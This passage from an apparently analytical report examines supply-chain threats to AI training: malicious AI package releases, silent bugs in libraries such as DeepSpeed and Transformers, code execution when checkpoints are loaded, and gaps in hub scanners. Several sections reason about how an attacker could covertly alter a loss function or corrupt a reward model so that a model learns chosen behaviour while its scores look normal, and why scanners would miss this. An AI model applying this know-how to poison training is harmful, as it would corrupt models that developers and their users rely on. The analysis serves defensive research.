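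In November 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) dates the uploads to 20:35 and 21:08 UTC on 17 November and reports that both were gone by 21:30. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they contained code to steal credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automated build service. At about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, the package would have been downloaded a little over 200 times in those 55 minutes.

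The code ran whenever Python started in an affected environment, even if the program did not use Agent Framework, so a training job in the same environment would have run it too. Five days later, Microsoft had still not explained how the attackers got in, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that at the start of December the company was advising customers to rebuild affected environments and renew any credentials that might have been exposed.

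### Why these attacks came to light quickly

The 2026 attacks with a known duration lasted about three hours or less, compared with 33 days for XZ Utils. This is partly because theft is conspicuous, since the code has to read files that the package has no reason to open and send their contents to an outside server. Security companies look for this behaviour, and Sonatype also recommends watching for unexpected background programs and large disguised files. The malicious versions of Lightning showed all of these signs.

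PyPI has also become faster at responding. Users have been able to report packages as malware since 2024, and 13 did so during the LiteLLM attack. When the same campaign hit telnyx, a package for telephone services, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block, but not until 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

These short times make a waiting period much more useful than it would have been against SolarWinds, event-stream or XZ Utils. PyPI recommends waiting three days before installing a new release, which would have protected users from six of the seven attacks. The exception, torchtriton, was online for about five days. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises users to make exceptions for those. It could also slow discovery, because users helped to uncover the attacks on Ultralytics, LiteLLM and xinference, and fewer could have done so if everyone had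 waited. Automatic scanners, however, found Lightning's malicious code without relying on a victim to discover it.

A change to training might go undetected for longer than any waiting period, because an altered loss function would leave little for a theft scanner to detect or for a user watching a server to notice.

### Why there are no known attacks on training

One possible reason is that attackers have little use for corrupted models. Stolen credentials are useful almost immediately. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that after another malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours to see which AI models they gave access to. Stolen publishing tokens also let attackers compromise more packages, which yield more tokens, according to PyPI's staff. Someone who corrupted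 a model would have to wait for the victim to finish training and deploy it, and even then might have no way to profit.

Some of these attackers, though, were evidently willing to cause damage for its own sake, not only to make money. Datadog Security Labs found that, during the campaign that led to the LiteLLM compromise, the attackers deployed code that erased machines whose settings suggested they were in Iran. *mistralai PyPI 2.4.6 Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the malicious mistralai package could also delete files in certain locations. The damage these attackers chose was immediate and obvious, but a government that wanted to weaken a rival's models might be more patient, as Russia's intelligence service was with SolarWinds.

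The other possible reason is that attacks on training have happened but nobody has found them. Suppose that attackers had made n separate attempts to corrupt training, each with the same chance d of becoming public. The probability that none would be known is

(1 − d)^n

The absence of known cases is strong evidence that no such attacks have occurred only if they are easy to detect. If there had been ten attempts, each with a 50% chance of discovery, the probability of hearing about none of them would be about 0.001. With a 5% chance of discovery, it would be 0.60. Nobody has measured how easy these attacks are to detect, but accidental bugs in shared training code have gone unnoticed for months or longer, even though no one was trying to hide them.

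The chance of discovery also depends on how the attacker gets in. The malicious versions of Lightning and mistralai had no matching release in the public source code, so anyone who compared the two could have noticed the mismatch without understanding what the code did. This comparison would work equally well for a changed loss function and a credential stealer. It would fail if the attacker had changed the source code itself, because the package and the repository would then match. The known cases are therefore better evidence that corrupted uploads to PyPI would be discovered than that malicious commits would be.

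Credential theft can also be a step towards corrupting training. Someone who steals a maintainer's publishing token can release a new version of that maintainer's package. The attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM and Intercom releases used this access to distribute ordinary malware, a choice that reflects their goals more than the limits of their access. If they had stolen a token for a training library, they could have changed the library's calculations.

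### Interference with training at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the company where verl began, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August, whom it accused of maliciously disrupting model training in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the disruption affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. It said that the intern had worked in its commercial technology team, not its AI laboratory, and that the disruption had not affected its commercial products or large language models.

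The Chinese press also claimed that the intern had put harmful code into shared model files, making colleagues' results fluctuate for no apparent reason. ByteDance did not confirm this in its statement. The company later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), and the intern reportedly denied responsibility.

If ByteDance's account is right, at least one person has had both the motive and the means to interfere with training. But an employee like the intern gets feedback from training runs, which an outsider who uploads a malicious package usually lacks. The intern was also accused of disrupting research, and disruption can succeed even if everyone notices that the results are bad. An attacker who wanted to plant a particular behaviour in a finished model would need the training to appear to work.

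## Accidental bugs that spread through shared training code

Developers have found several bugs in shared libraries that changed what models learned without raising an error. Nobody hid these bugs or chose their effects, so they are weak evidence of whether an attacker could steer a model. But they show that faulty training can appear to work for a long time, and that a fault in shared code can spread far before anybody corrects it.

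### An error in averaging

Training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A large batch of examples produces a steadier gradient than a small one, but it may not fit in a GPU's memory. Many libraries therefore use gradient accumulation, in which they process several small batches in turn and add up the gradients before updating the weights. In the example in Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four batches of eight examples replace one batch of 32.

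The result should match that of a single large batch. In Transformers and several other libraries it did not, because the code calculated the mean loss per token in each small batch and then took the mean of those means. Suppose one batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1:

Correct average: (10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.1

Mean of the two means: (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

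The second calculation gives each batch half of the total weight, so a token in the short batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The error disappears when every batch has the same number of tokens, as is normal in pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of equal length. In supervised fine-tuning, answers vary in length, so the error affects almost every step. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces the mistake to code inherited from pretraining.

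The developers of the fine-tuning tool Unsloth publicised the problem in October 2024. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024) credit one researcher with noticing it in 2021 and another with rediscovering it the week before they wrote. Both saw a higher loss with accumulation than without. A popular explanation was rounding error, which would have been harmless and hard to avoid. The Unsloth developers tested this by removing the division by the number of tokens. The loss curves then matched, which showed that the averaging was at fault. They released a fix on 15 October, and by 17 October they had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its own training code.

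The measured effect was small. Daniel and Michael trained the same add-on weights with and without accumulation and calculated the distance between the results. Rounding alone produced a distance of 0.0068, while the faulty averaging produced distances of 0.0196 to 0.0286, which grew with the number of small batches. Their proof that the error always raises the loss assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length. If the losses in the example above were swapped, the correct average would be 1.9 and the faulty one would still be 1.5, so the error would lower the loss.

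The bug remained in other libraries after it was publicly explained and fixed in the most widely used one. verl corrected it in November 2025, more than a year later. OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had it in April 2026, when Limozin and colleagues submitted a correction to OpenRLHF. Each library had its own copy of the faulty calculation and had to be fixed separately.

### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

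A more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, one layer further down. The optimizer is the code that turns gradients into new weights. DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory to save GPU memory, which is called CPU offloading. From September 2024, in two of DeepSpeed's memory-saving modes, the code copied only the first small batch's gradient to main memory. The GPU added up the other gradients correctly, but the optimizer never received them. With four small batches per update, the model would have learned from only a quarter of its data.

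Nothing crashed, and the models still improved. One likely reason is that the affected runs used the Adam optimizer, which scales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so gradients that are too small do not necessarily produce steps that are too small.

DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to correct an error in how the code counted small batches, introduced the bug. A comment on that change had already pointed out the new fault, according to the developers' description of the eventual correction, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. Both the comment and the faulty code were public, unlike the malicious files in the XZ archive, but the bug lasted about a year and a half, until Limozin and colleagues submitted a fix that moved a single function call.

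Any library that used DeepSpeed in these modes, including TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, inherited the bug. verl was unaffected because its training code did not use DeepSpeed. Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with different versions of OpenRLHF and then with verl. They ran the training three times with each version. The overall average in the table covers five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

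| Training code | AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | MMLU-Pro | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 25.8 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 28.7 | 44.0 | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 35.1 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 34.9 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| verl | 33.6 | 50.2 | 53.8 |

The optimizer bug accounts for most of the 5.7-point gap. Fixing only the averaging error added 0.8 points, no more than the typical variation between repeated runs. The charts developers watch during training showed both faults. The optimizer bug raised the loss and greatly reduced the size of the gradients, while the averaging error made the loss more erratic. But a developer with only the faulty run would have had no correct curve to compare it with.

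The code around this bug has had other faults. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes how DeepSpeed silently discarded all but the last of several gradients. Another bug, in DeepSpeed versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10, left part of the gradient out of the average across GPUs. By the developers' formula, the error with eight GPUs and four small batches would be 7/8 × 1/4, or about 22% of the gradient per update. Users could notice it only because set-ups that should have been equivalent produced different loss curves.

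No one has counted the training runs that the optimizer bug affected. Teams use offloading mainly when they are short of GPU memory, so the largest laboratories may rarely have used the faulty code. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Four reports name one of the seven training libraries in the study: slime for GLM-4.5, AReaL for two reports on the Ling and Ring models, and Nvidia's NeMo-RL for Nemotron 3 Ultra. None names TRL, OpenRLHF or verl, and most of the other nine describe in-house systems.

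### Research results that depended on the bugs

The clearest evidence of harm comes from research on "mixed-policy" training, which combines supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead of doing one after the other. Several papers reported that this worked better than the standard sequence. The new methods ran in verl, but the supervised fine-tuning they were compared with often ran in OpenRLHF or LLaMA-Factory. The optimizer bug therefore weakened the supervised fine-tuning results but not those of the new methods.

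Limozin and colleagues repeated the standard sequence with correct code, using the same roughly 46,000 mathematics problems as the earlier papers. On six mathematics benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning alone averaged 52.2, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 57.0. The best of the five mixed-policy methods, SRFT, had a reported score of 53.2. LUFFY, whose training set-up the others had followed, had a reported score of 50.1 but scored 46.3 when the team reproduced it. Even a shortened version of the standard sequence, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, scored 55.6 and used less computing power than LUFFY. The gap was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, where the standard sequence averaged 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method 21.5. SRFT still scored higher than the standard sequence on benchmarks outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9.

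These results overturn the published comparisons, but software bugs explain only some of those comparisons. SRFT trained its baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues tried SRFT's settings in verl, the average on the six benchmarks in the table fell from 53.8 to 48.3, which happens to be the score of OpenRLHF with both bugs. Someone who saw only the score could not have told a broken optimizer from poor settings, which are much more common.

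Researchers also seem to have mistaken an effect of the bug for a limitation of the model. The earlier papers gave Llama-3.1-8B a simplified prompt because it reportedly could not follow the full one. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the full prompt without difficulty, which suggests that the earlier versions were undertrained.

Fewer research teams ran the faulty code than the number of affected papers might suggest. LUFFY used OpenRLHF with the affected settings. ReLIFT used LLaMA-Factory but did not release its exact configuration, and HPT gave few details of its configuration. Prefix-RFT took its baselines from LUFFY. A wrong result can therefore spread through citation as well as through software, and repairing the library does not correct published results.

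### Errors in the reward

The bugs in gradient accumulation and DeepSpeed mostly made models learn less well, but errors in the reward can make a model learn the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from a team at OpenAI that was training a language model on human ratings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that a reorganisation of the team's code reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the model still wrote natural language.

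The team had told its human raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. Because the reward was reversed, the model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line.

This accident is closer than the others to what an attacker might want, because it pushed the model towards a specific kind of behaviour. The ratings already identified bad behaviour in detail, so reversing a single sign was enough to train the model to produce it. But the behaviour was obvious because it appeared in every answer.

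Subtler errors can also push a model toward particular behaviour. Automatic checkers for mathematics and programming can have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a checker that accepts the first number in a response. A random mistake in supervised data adds noise, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely even if they score highly because of a bug. In the paper's controlled experiments, simple search and methods resembling reinforcement learning could reliably find such answers. In these cases, the model learns whatever behaviour happens to exploit the accidental bug.

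Models sometimes keep improving despite a faulty training signal. During reinforcement learning for DR Tulu, a model for research tasks that involve searching for information, the developers accidentally ran out of credits for their search service. *DR Tulu* (2025) shows dips in reward and answer length, but the model generally kept improving in most tests. The developers took this as a sign of robustness. It also makes faults harder to detect, because developers have little reason to investigate a run that succeeds with a broken tool.

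*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists dozens of failures, drawn from Verma's own runs on one or a few GPUs and from the libraries' public bug reports. In one verl bug, if the model never produced an end marker, the code treated the padding after its answer as part of the answer. This distorted the drift penalty, the advantages and the loss, and Verma considers the bug especially dangerous because nothing reveals it. In TRL, one combination of memory settings left the generation engine with outdated weights. That bug also raised no error, but the reward stayed flat, which was a visible sign of trouble. Verma does not report how many users each bug affected.

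The drift penalty has a less obvious problem, which Verma says affects nearly every implementation of GRPO. Libraries estimate the model's divergence from the starting model with a formula that is correct on average but has the wrong gradient. A chart of the drift can therefore look right while the penalty pushes the model in a somewhat wrong direction. Pan reports that a NeMo-RL developer added an optional correction in June 2025, then withdrew it because experiments showed no benefit. A year later, the corrected gradient became standard in NeMo-RL for every run that uses the penalty. Small faults like this may persist because fixing them does not visibly improve anything.

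### Why tests and reviews miss these bugs

The shared libraries have many tests. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,748 test functions and 313 bug fixes from 2024 in Transformers and vLLM. The most common symptom was a crash, but 120 of the bugs instead made the software produce wrong results. The tests caught only 14 of the 230 bugs in Transformers when developers introduced them.

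The researchers then ran the tests on code containing 139 of the Transformers bugs to find out why the tests had missed them. In 45 cases, no test ran the faulty function. In 58, the tests ran the function but not with the inputs or settings that triggered the bug. The remaining 36 bugs are the most worrying for training, because the tests ran the faulty code and still passed. These tests often checked only the shape or type of a result. One checked that a table of numbers had the right dimensions after a resize, but not that the model still scaled the numbers correctly.

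The 6% detection rate probably understates how well the tests work, because the sample excludes bugs that developers caught before adding their code to the library. But the sample also excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, which are more likely to be silent.

Lower layers have similar problems. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and a similar library, Colossal-AI. One bug made Colossal-AI load the same prompts repeatedly, and another made DeepSpeed's optimizer use a default learning rate instead of the intended one. A third crashed OpenRLHF during training, and its users complained promptly. Some bugs are hard to investigate because they appear only at scale. One occurred on a machine with eight large GPUs and a terabyte of memory, and a user with less hardware failed to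 reproduce it.

Nearly half of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer. The original mistakes may often have been just as small, which makes them easy to overlook in review. Reviewers also have to keep up with a fast-moving field. GSPO, a new reinforcement learning method, reached five libraries within three to seven days of its publication. Pan examined 88 accepted changes that added recent methods to these libraries. Maintainers accepted 41 of them with a concern still unresolved. In 17, nobody except the proposer had commented, and only 26 included training results. Most concerns were about design, missing tests or documentation, so an unresolved concern does not mean that the change was faulty.

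Users rarely report training failures in these projects. Among 7,075 issues and discussions opened between January 2025 and October 2026, Pan found 48 such reports. Almost half described a collapse without naming a cause, and another 12 blamed a mismatch between the probabilities calculated during generation and during training. The search could have missed some reports, but a random sample of 250 other threads contained none. A bug that makes a model only a few points worse gives users much less reason to file a report than a collapse does, because they do not know how good the model should have been.

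### Comparing one library with another

The most effective check on the DeepSpeed bug was training the same model on the same data with different software. Limozin and colleagues compared the repaired optimizer with DeepSpeed's version that stays on the GPU and with verl's optimizer, which comes from PyTorch. The loss and gradient sizes agreed, and the final scores differed by only 0.2 points. Developers can run this kind of comparison without knowing what the bug is, or even that one exists. It would work equally well against a deliberate change if the change affected only one of the libraries and altered something the developers measured.

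Libraries are often less independent than they look, so comparing them can miss a bug they share. Early versions of verl had the same averaging error as OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, so comparing the three would not have revealed it. vLLM's developers often test their library by comparing its output with that of Transformers, and Jiang and colleagues warn that vLLM could inherit any errors in Transformers. Comparing TRL with OpenRLHF would also have missed the optimizer bug if both had used DeepSpeed in the same mode. A comparison is useful only if the libraries use different software in the layer that contains the fault, and nearly all of these libraries depend on PyTorch.

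Disagreement between libraries is also hard to interpret. Verma notes that the same recipe can give different numbers in TRL and verl because they average the loss differently by default. Defaults also change within a library, as when TRL adopted a new averaging method in August 2025. In addition, a single training run can be two or more points away from the average of repeated runs. A one-point gap between two libraries could therefore be due to a bug, a different default or chance. Telling these apart takes several runs with each library, which few organisations can afford for a large model. Even with models of seven and eight billion parameters, Limozin and colleagues ran their reproductions of LUFFY and ReLIFT only once because of the cost.

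### How long the bugs lasted

| Fault | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging error in Transformers | About three years after somebody first noticed it | Higher loss with accumulation than without |
| Averaging error in OpenRLHF | Still present 18 months after the fix in Transformers | Examination of the code and comparison with verl |
| DeepSpeed optimizer bug | About a year and a half | An early comment, then a comparison with other optimizers |
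| Reversed reward at OpenAI | One training run | The model's answers |

The malicious AI packages of 2026 stayed online for minutes or hours. PyTorch Lightning's malicious versions were up for about 42 minutes, and the DeepSpeed bug lasted nearly 20,000 times as long. The bug also lasted about twice as long as the SolarWinds attack went undiscovered, even though DeepSpeed's developers, unlike the SolarWinds hackers, were not trying to hide anything.

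The comparison is not entirely fair, because the bugs that people write about are likely to be the ones that lasted unusually long or did unusual harm. Many others presumably disappear within days. The DeepSpeed bug also appeared only with a particular combination of settings, so fewer people had the chance to notice it than the library's popularity would suggest. But the gap is far too large for these factors to explain all of it. Theft scanners do not check for gradients that are too small, so a deliberate change to a training calculation would be more like the DeepSpeed bug than a credential stealer.

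In two of these cases, somebody noticed the fault long before the library's maintainers fixed it. One person's discovery protects other users only if that person recognises that the problem is serious and persuades the maintainers to fix it, and the users then install the repaired version. An attacker who had become a maintainer, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils, could answer a report of a fault with a plausible excuse.

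None of these accidents shows that an attacker could choose what a model learns. The optimizer bug reduced what models learned from their data, and the averaging error gave some tokens too much weight. Neither Limozin and colleagues nor Daniel and Michael tested whether the models refused harmful requests more or less often. The effects also varied with each user's settings and data. An attacker would need an effect that was more consistent, and less obvious than the reversed reward.

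An attacker's change might also be harder to discover than an accidental bug. The optimizer bug lowered benchmark scores, and researchers compete to raise those scores, so someone was likely to look for the cause eventually. They would not have that reason to investigate a change that left the scores alone and affected only how a model responded to certain rare requests.

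## Measurements of model hubs and of how checkpoints are loaded

The bugs in Transformers and DeepSpeed reached users as library code. An alignment run usually also loads at least one checkpoint that someone else made, such as the starting model or a finished reward model, and some checkpoints include their own code. Several research teams have counted how many public models include code and how many projects use models that a security scanner has flagged.

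### Why loading a checkpoint can run code

Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and that a small interpreter inside Python carries them out one by one. Some of these instructions import a function and call it. Legitimate models need this to reconstruct their components, but the interpreter will call almost any Python function, including one that runs system commands. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run code on any machine that loads it, even if the user never runs the model.

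A model's repository can also contain ordinary Python files. Weights need code to run them, and Transformers may not yet support a new design, so the model's developers publish the missing code with the weights. For example, DeepSeek-R1's repository included a script defining the model's configuration (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*). Transformers runs such files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs.

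Even a plain text configuration file can cause code to run if the software that reads it doesn't check it carefully enough. Keras, a deep learning library, stores a description of a model's layers as text and looks up each component by name. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined Keras and Skops, a tool for sharing simpler statistical models, because both advertised safe loading of complete models. The study found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which let a malicious file run code during loading. The developers have fixed all six, but Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", because "models are code".

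In alignment training, code that runs when a checkpoint is loaded often runs in the same program that later computes the loss. Like a malicious package, this code could steal credentials or, in principle, change the loss calculation. None of the hub studies reports a case in which the loss calculation was changed this way.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file stores only the values of the weights, with no code to run. Independent security auditors have reviewed the format. GGUF, a format designed for running language models quickly, also stores only data.

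A safetensors file still needs a program to turn its weights into a working model. Digregorio and colleagues point out that when only weights are shared, users still have to trust that program. For a common architecture the program is the Transformers library, but for a new one it may be custom code in the model's repository. A repository can therefore offer its weights in safetensors and still require the user to turn on trust_remote_code.

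The safetensors format also does not restrict what the weights have learned. A reward model trained to overrate a certain kind of answer would still load normally. Converting a corrupted checkpoint from pickle to safetensors would remove any malicious instructions in the file but preserve the model's behaviour.

### How common pickle and custom code are

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 qualifying repositories contained a pickle file. Monthly downloads from such repositories had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). However, these figures cover whole repositories, and about 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of those users may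 never have opened the pickle file.

Newer models use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3%. This figure is not directly comparable with that of Kellas and colleagues, who included repositories of any age and identified formats by file extension alone. Qin and colleagues checked the uncertain files and found 580 that looked like pickle but did not need it. Some of the pickle files came from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

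PyTorch has a restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6, that lets a pickle file call only a short list of approved functions. It also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues inspected 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a file that the loader would reject. The developers of flair, a text analysis library, turned the restriction off to keep their models working, so their users lost its protection without choosing to.

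Custom code is rarer than pickle files on model hubs. Siddiq and colleagues searched five hubs for repositories with files that can run when a user loads the model.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
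| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

Models with custom code are a small share of those on Hugging Face but still number many, and 64.4% of them generate text, as the models in alignment training do. New repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. A popular new model quickly leads to thousands of modified versions, many by people the original developer has never met.

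The researchers then looked for problems in the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading. One tool reported weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were minor issues of programming style. Its more serious findings included 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face, in which a model's code fetches further files without adequate checks. A search for known malware patterns found matches in 2,562 repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design. The study therefore shows how many models could run harmful code but gives almost no evidence that any do.

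These numbers are also weak evidence about the largest laboratories. A laboratory that trains its own starting model may load nothing from a public hub, and Siddiq and colleagues warn that private collections may have different security problems. An academic group or a small company that fine-tunes an open model is much closer to the population in these studies.

### What scanners miss

Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, only Hugging Face documents automatic scanning of uploaded models. Digregorio and colleagues tested its scanners, with the company's permission, by uploading an example of each of their six vulnerabilities several weeks after the details became public. Hugging Face labelled three files unsafe and two safe, and never gave a final result for the sixth. The two files labelled safe were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The scanners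 also labelled harmless Keras models unsafe because they contained a type of layer that can hold code, regardless of what the layer did.

False alarms are common with pickle as well. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the pickle scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about one in four. Users who see that many false alarms may learn to ignore warnings. Other malicious files go undetected because the scanner reads them slightly differently from the software that later loads them.

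Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, including three that appear in Hugging Face's warnings to users, on the repositories they had collected. The scanners found nothing in the custom code that runs during loading, but they mainly inspect model files, so this result is no evidence that the code is harmless.

Labels and option names affect how safe people feel. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models and showed them short programs that loaded a model in Keras. When the program turned on "safe mode", average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of ten, and the number who worried about hidden code fell from 44 to eight. Nearly three-quarters said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and professional contacts. But Siddiq and colleagues found similar confusion in 612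 online posts by developers, some of whom thought trust_remote_code only let Transformers read a model's description.

Better scanners are possible. The tool that Qin and colleagues built caught all 92 malicious pickle models in their tests and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. In a later paper, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, the Milan group behind the Keras findings (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) instead ran models and watched for unexpected actions, such as opening a network connection. They tested this on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and several dozen known attacks, and reported no missed attacks and no false alarms. But they count only harm to the computer as an attack and explicitly exclude changes to a model's predictions, so a reward model with corrupted weights would pass.

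### How flagged models spread

A dangerous file on a hub does harm only when someone loads it, so Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for places where people use such files. They searched public code and Hugging Face's own records for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
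|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuning, as the starting model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One of the flagged models, a small sentiment classifier, appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted applications. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which have moved to safetensors. The most frequently mentioned model, however, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

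These counts measure exposure, and the number of actual victims could be far lower. Some programs that name a flagged model may never have run, and some flagged models are not malicious, as the false alarms show. The true exposure could also be higher, because the search missed all private code and any program that assembles a model's name while running.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories used the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of a hash or the model's origin. Some programs tested a condition before loading, but only to choose a model or see whether a copy was already on the machine. The team found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged file in a way that matched the reported weakness. In 261 of them, the programmer had left out or disabled an available safeguard. The figure of 261 may overstate the danger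 because it includes PyTorch calls that do not mention the restricted loader, which recent versions use by default.

Malicious instructions in a pickle file would not normally survive when a developer fine-tunes the model and saves the weights to a new file, but learned behaviour stored in the weights might, since fine-tuning starts from those weights. The 419 new models are therefore better evidence of how corrupted weights could spread than of how many files are dangerous. This evidence is incomplete because it relies on developers to state which model they started from.

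### Models with several parents

A model can descend from more than one other model. Cesarano and Monperrus describe two common ways this happens. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a teacher, so the result depends on both the teacher and the training examples. In merging, a developer combines the weights of several checkpoints without further training, and the result may inherit something from each. Recent recipes that use many specialists to teach one final model give it even more parents. Kimi K3, for example, has at least nine because it learned from nine specialists.

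If a dataset or model turns out to be corrupt, somebody has to find every model derived from it. Cesarano and Monperrus show how this can fail, using the example of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list those models, because no software linked the dataset to them. The users of a corrupted reward model would be at least as hard to trace, because the reward model is not part of the finished model.

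Cesarano and Monperrus argue that ordinary defences also fail because training is not repeatable. With conventional software, an investigator can often rebuild a program from its declared inputs and compare the hashes. But two training runs with the same data and code usually produce different weights, so a mismatch would not show tampering. They add that SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for recording how software was made, assume that each product has a single parent and that anyone can repeat the steps.

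The argument about repeatability is the stronger of the two, because an outsider could not confirm a list of parent models by repeating the training and would have to trust whoever wrote it. Listing nine parent models would not be much harder than recording the many source files and packages in an ordinary program, which developers already manage to do.

### What developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face. They then read a random sample of 753 and sorted the problems and solutions by type. Only 320 of all the discussions, about one in a thousand, referred to an entry in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so anyone relying on that catalogue would miss most of the security issues developers discuss.

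The total is a poor measure of attacks because the researchers also counted accidents. The most common problem, found in about 35% of the sample, was incompatible software that caused crashes or instability. Dependency problems, including outdated packages and a few that antivirus software had identified as malicious, appeared in 24%. Unsafe file loading came up 85 times, so at least some developers know about the dangers of pickle.

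Developers offered far fewer solutions to problems in models and data than to problems in software. About 24% of the discussions included a solution related to dependencies, such as changing a package's version, while 4% included one for a model's behaviour and fewer than 1% one for data.

### The missing count of reward models

None of these studies counts reward models separately, so they do not show how many projects reuse the same few reward models or how many of those projects pin a version. Siddiq and colleagues group models by task, and a reward model could fall into several of their categories. Nguyen and colleagues list 16 software frameworks through which projects use flagged models, but none is an alignment training library. Projects that train with TRL may appear under Transformers, which TRL uses to load models.

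Download figures cannot fill this gap because repeated downloads and internal copies distort them, as they do for packages. A useful count would identify separate projects and record which version of the reward model each one loaded.

The version matters because the owner of a Hugging Face repository, or someone who has stolen the owner's access, can replace its files without changing its name. Hugging Face advises developers to pin a model to a specific commit, which fixes the files they receive, but does not require it. OpenRLHF's example command includes a model name but no commit. Pinning would protect a project from later replacements, but not from a reward model that was already corrupt when the project chose it.

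## Experiments with tampered training code

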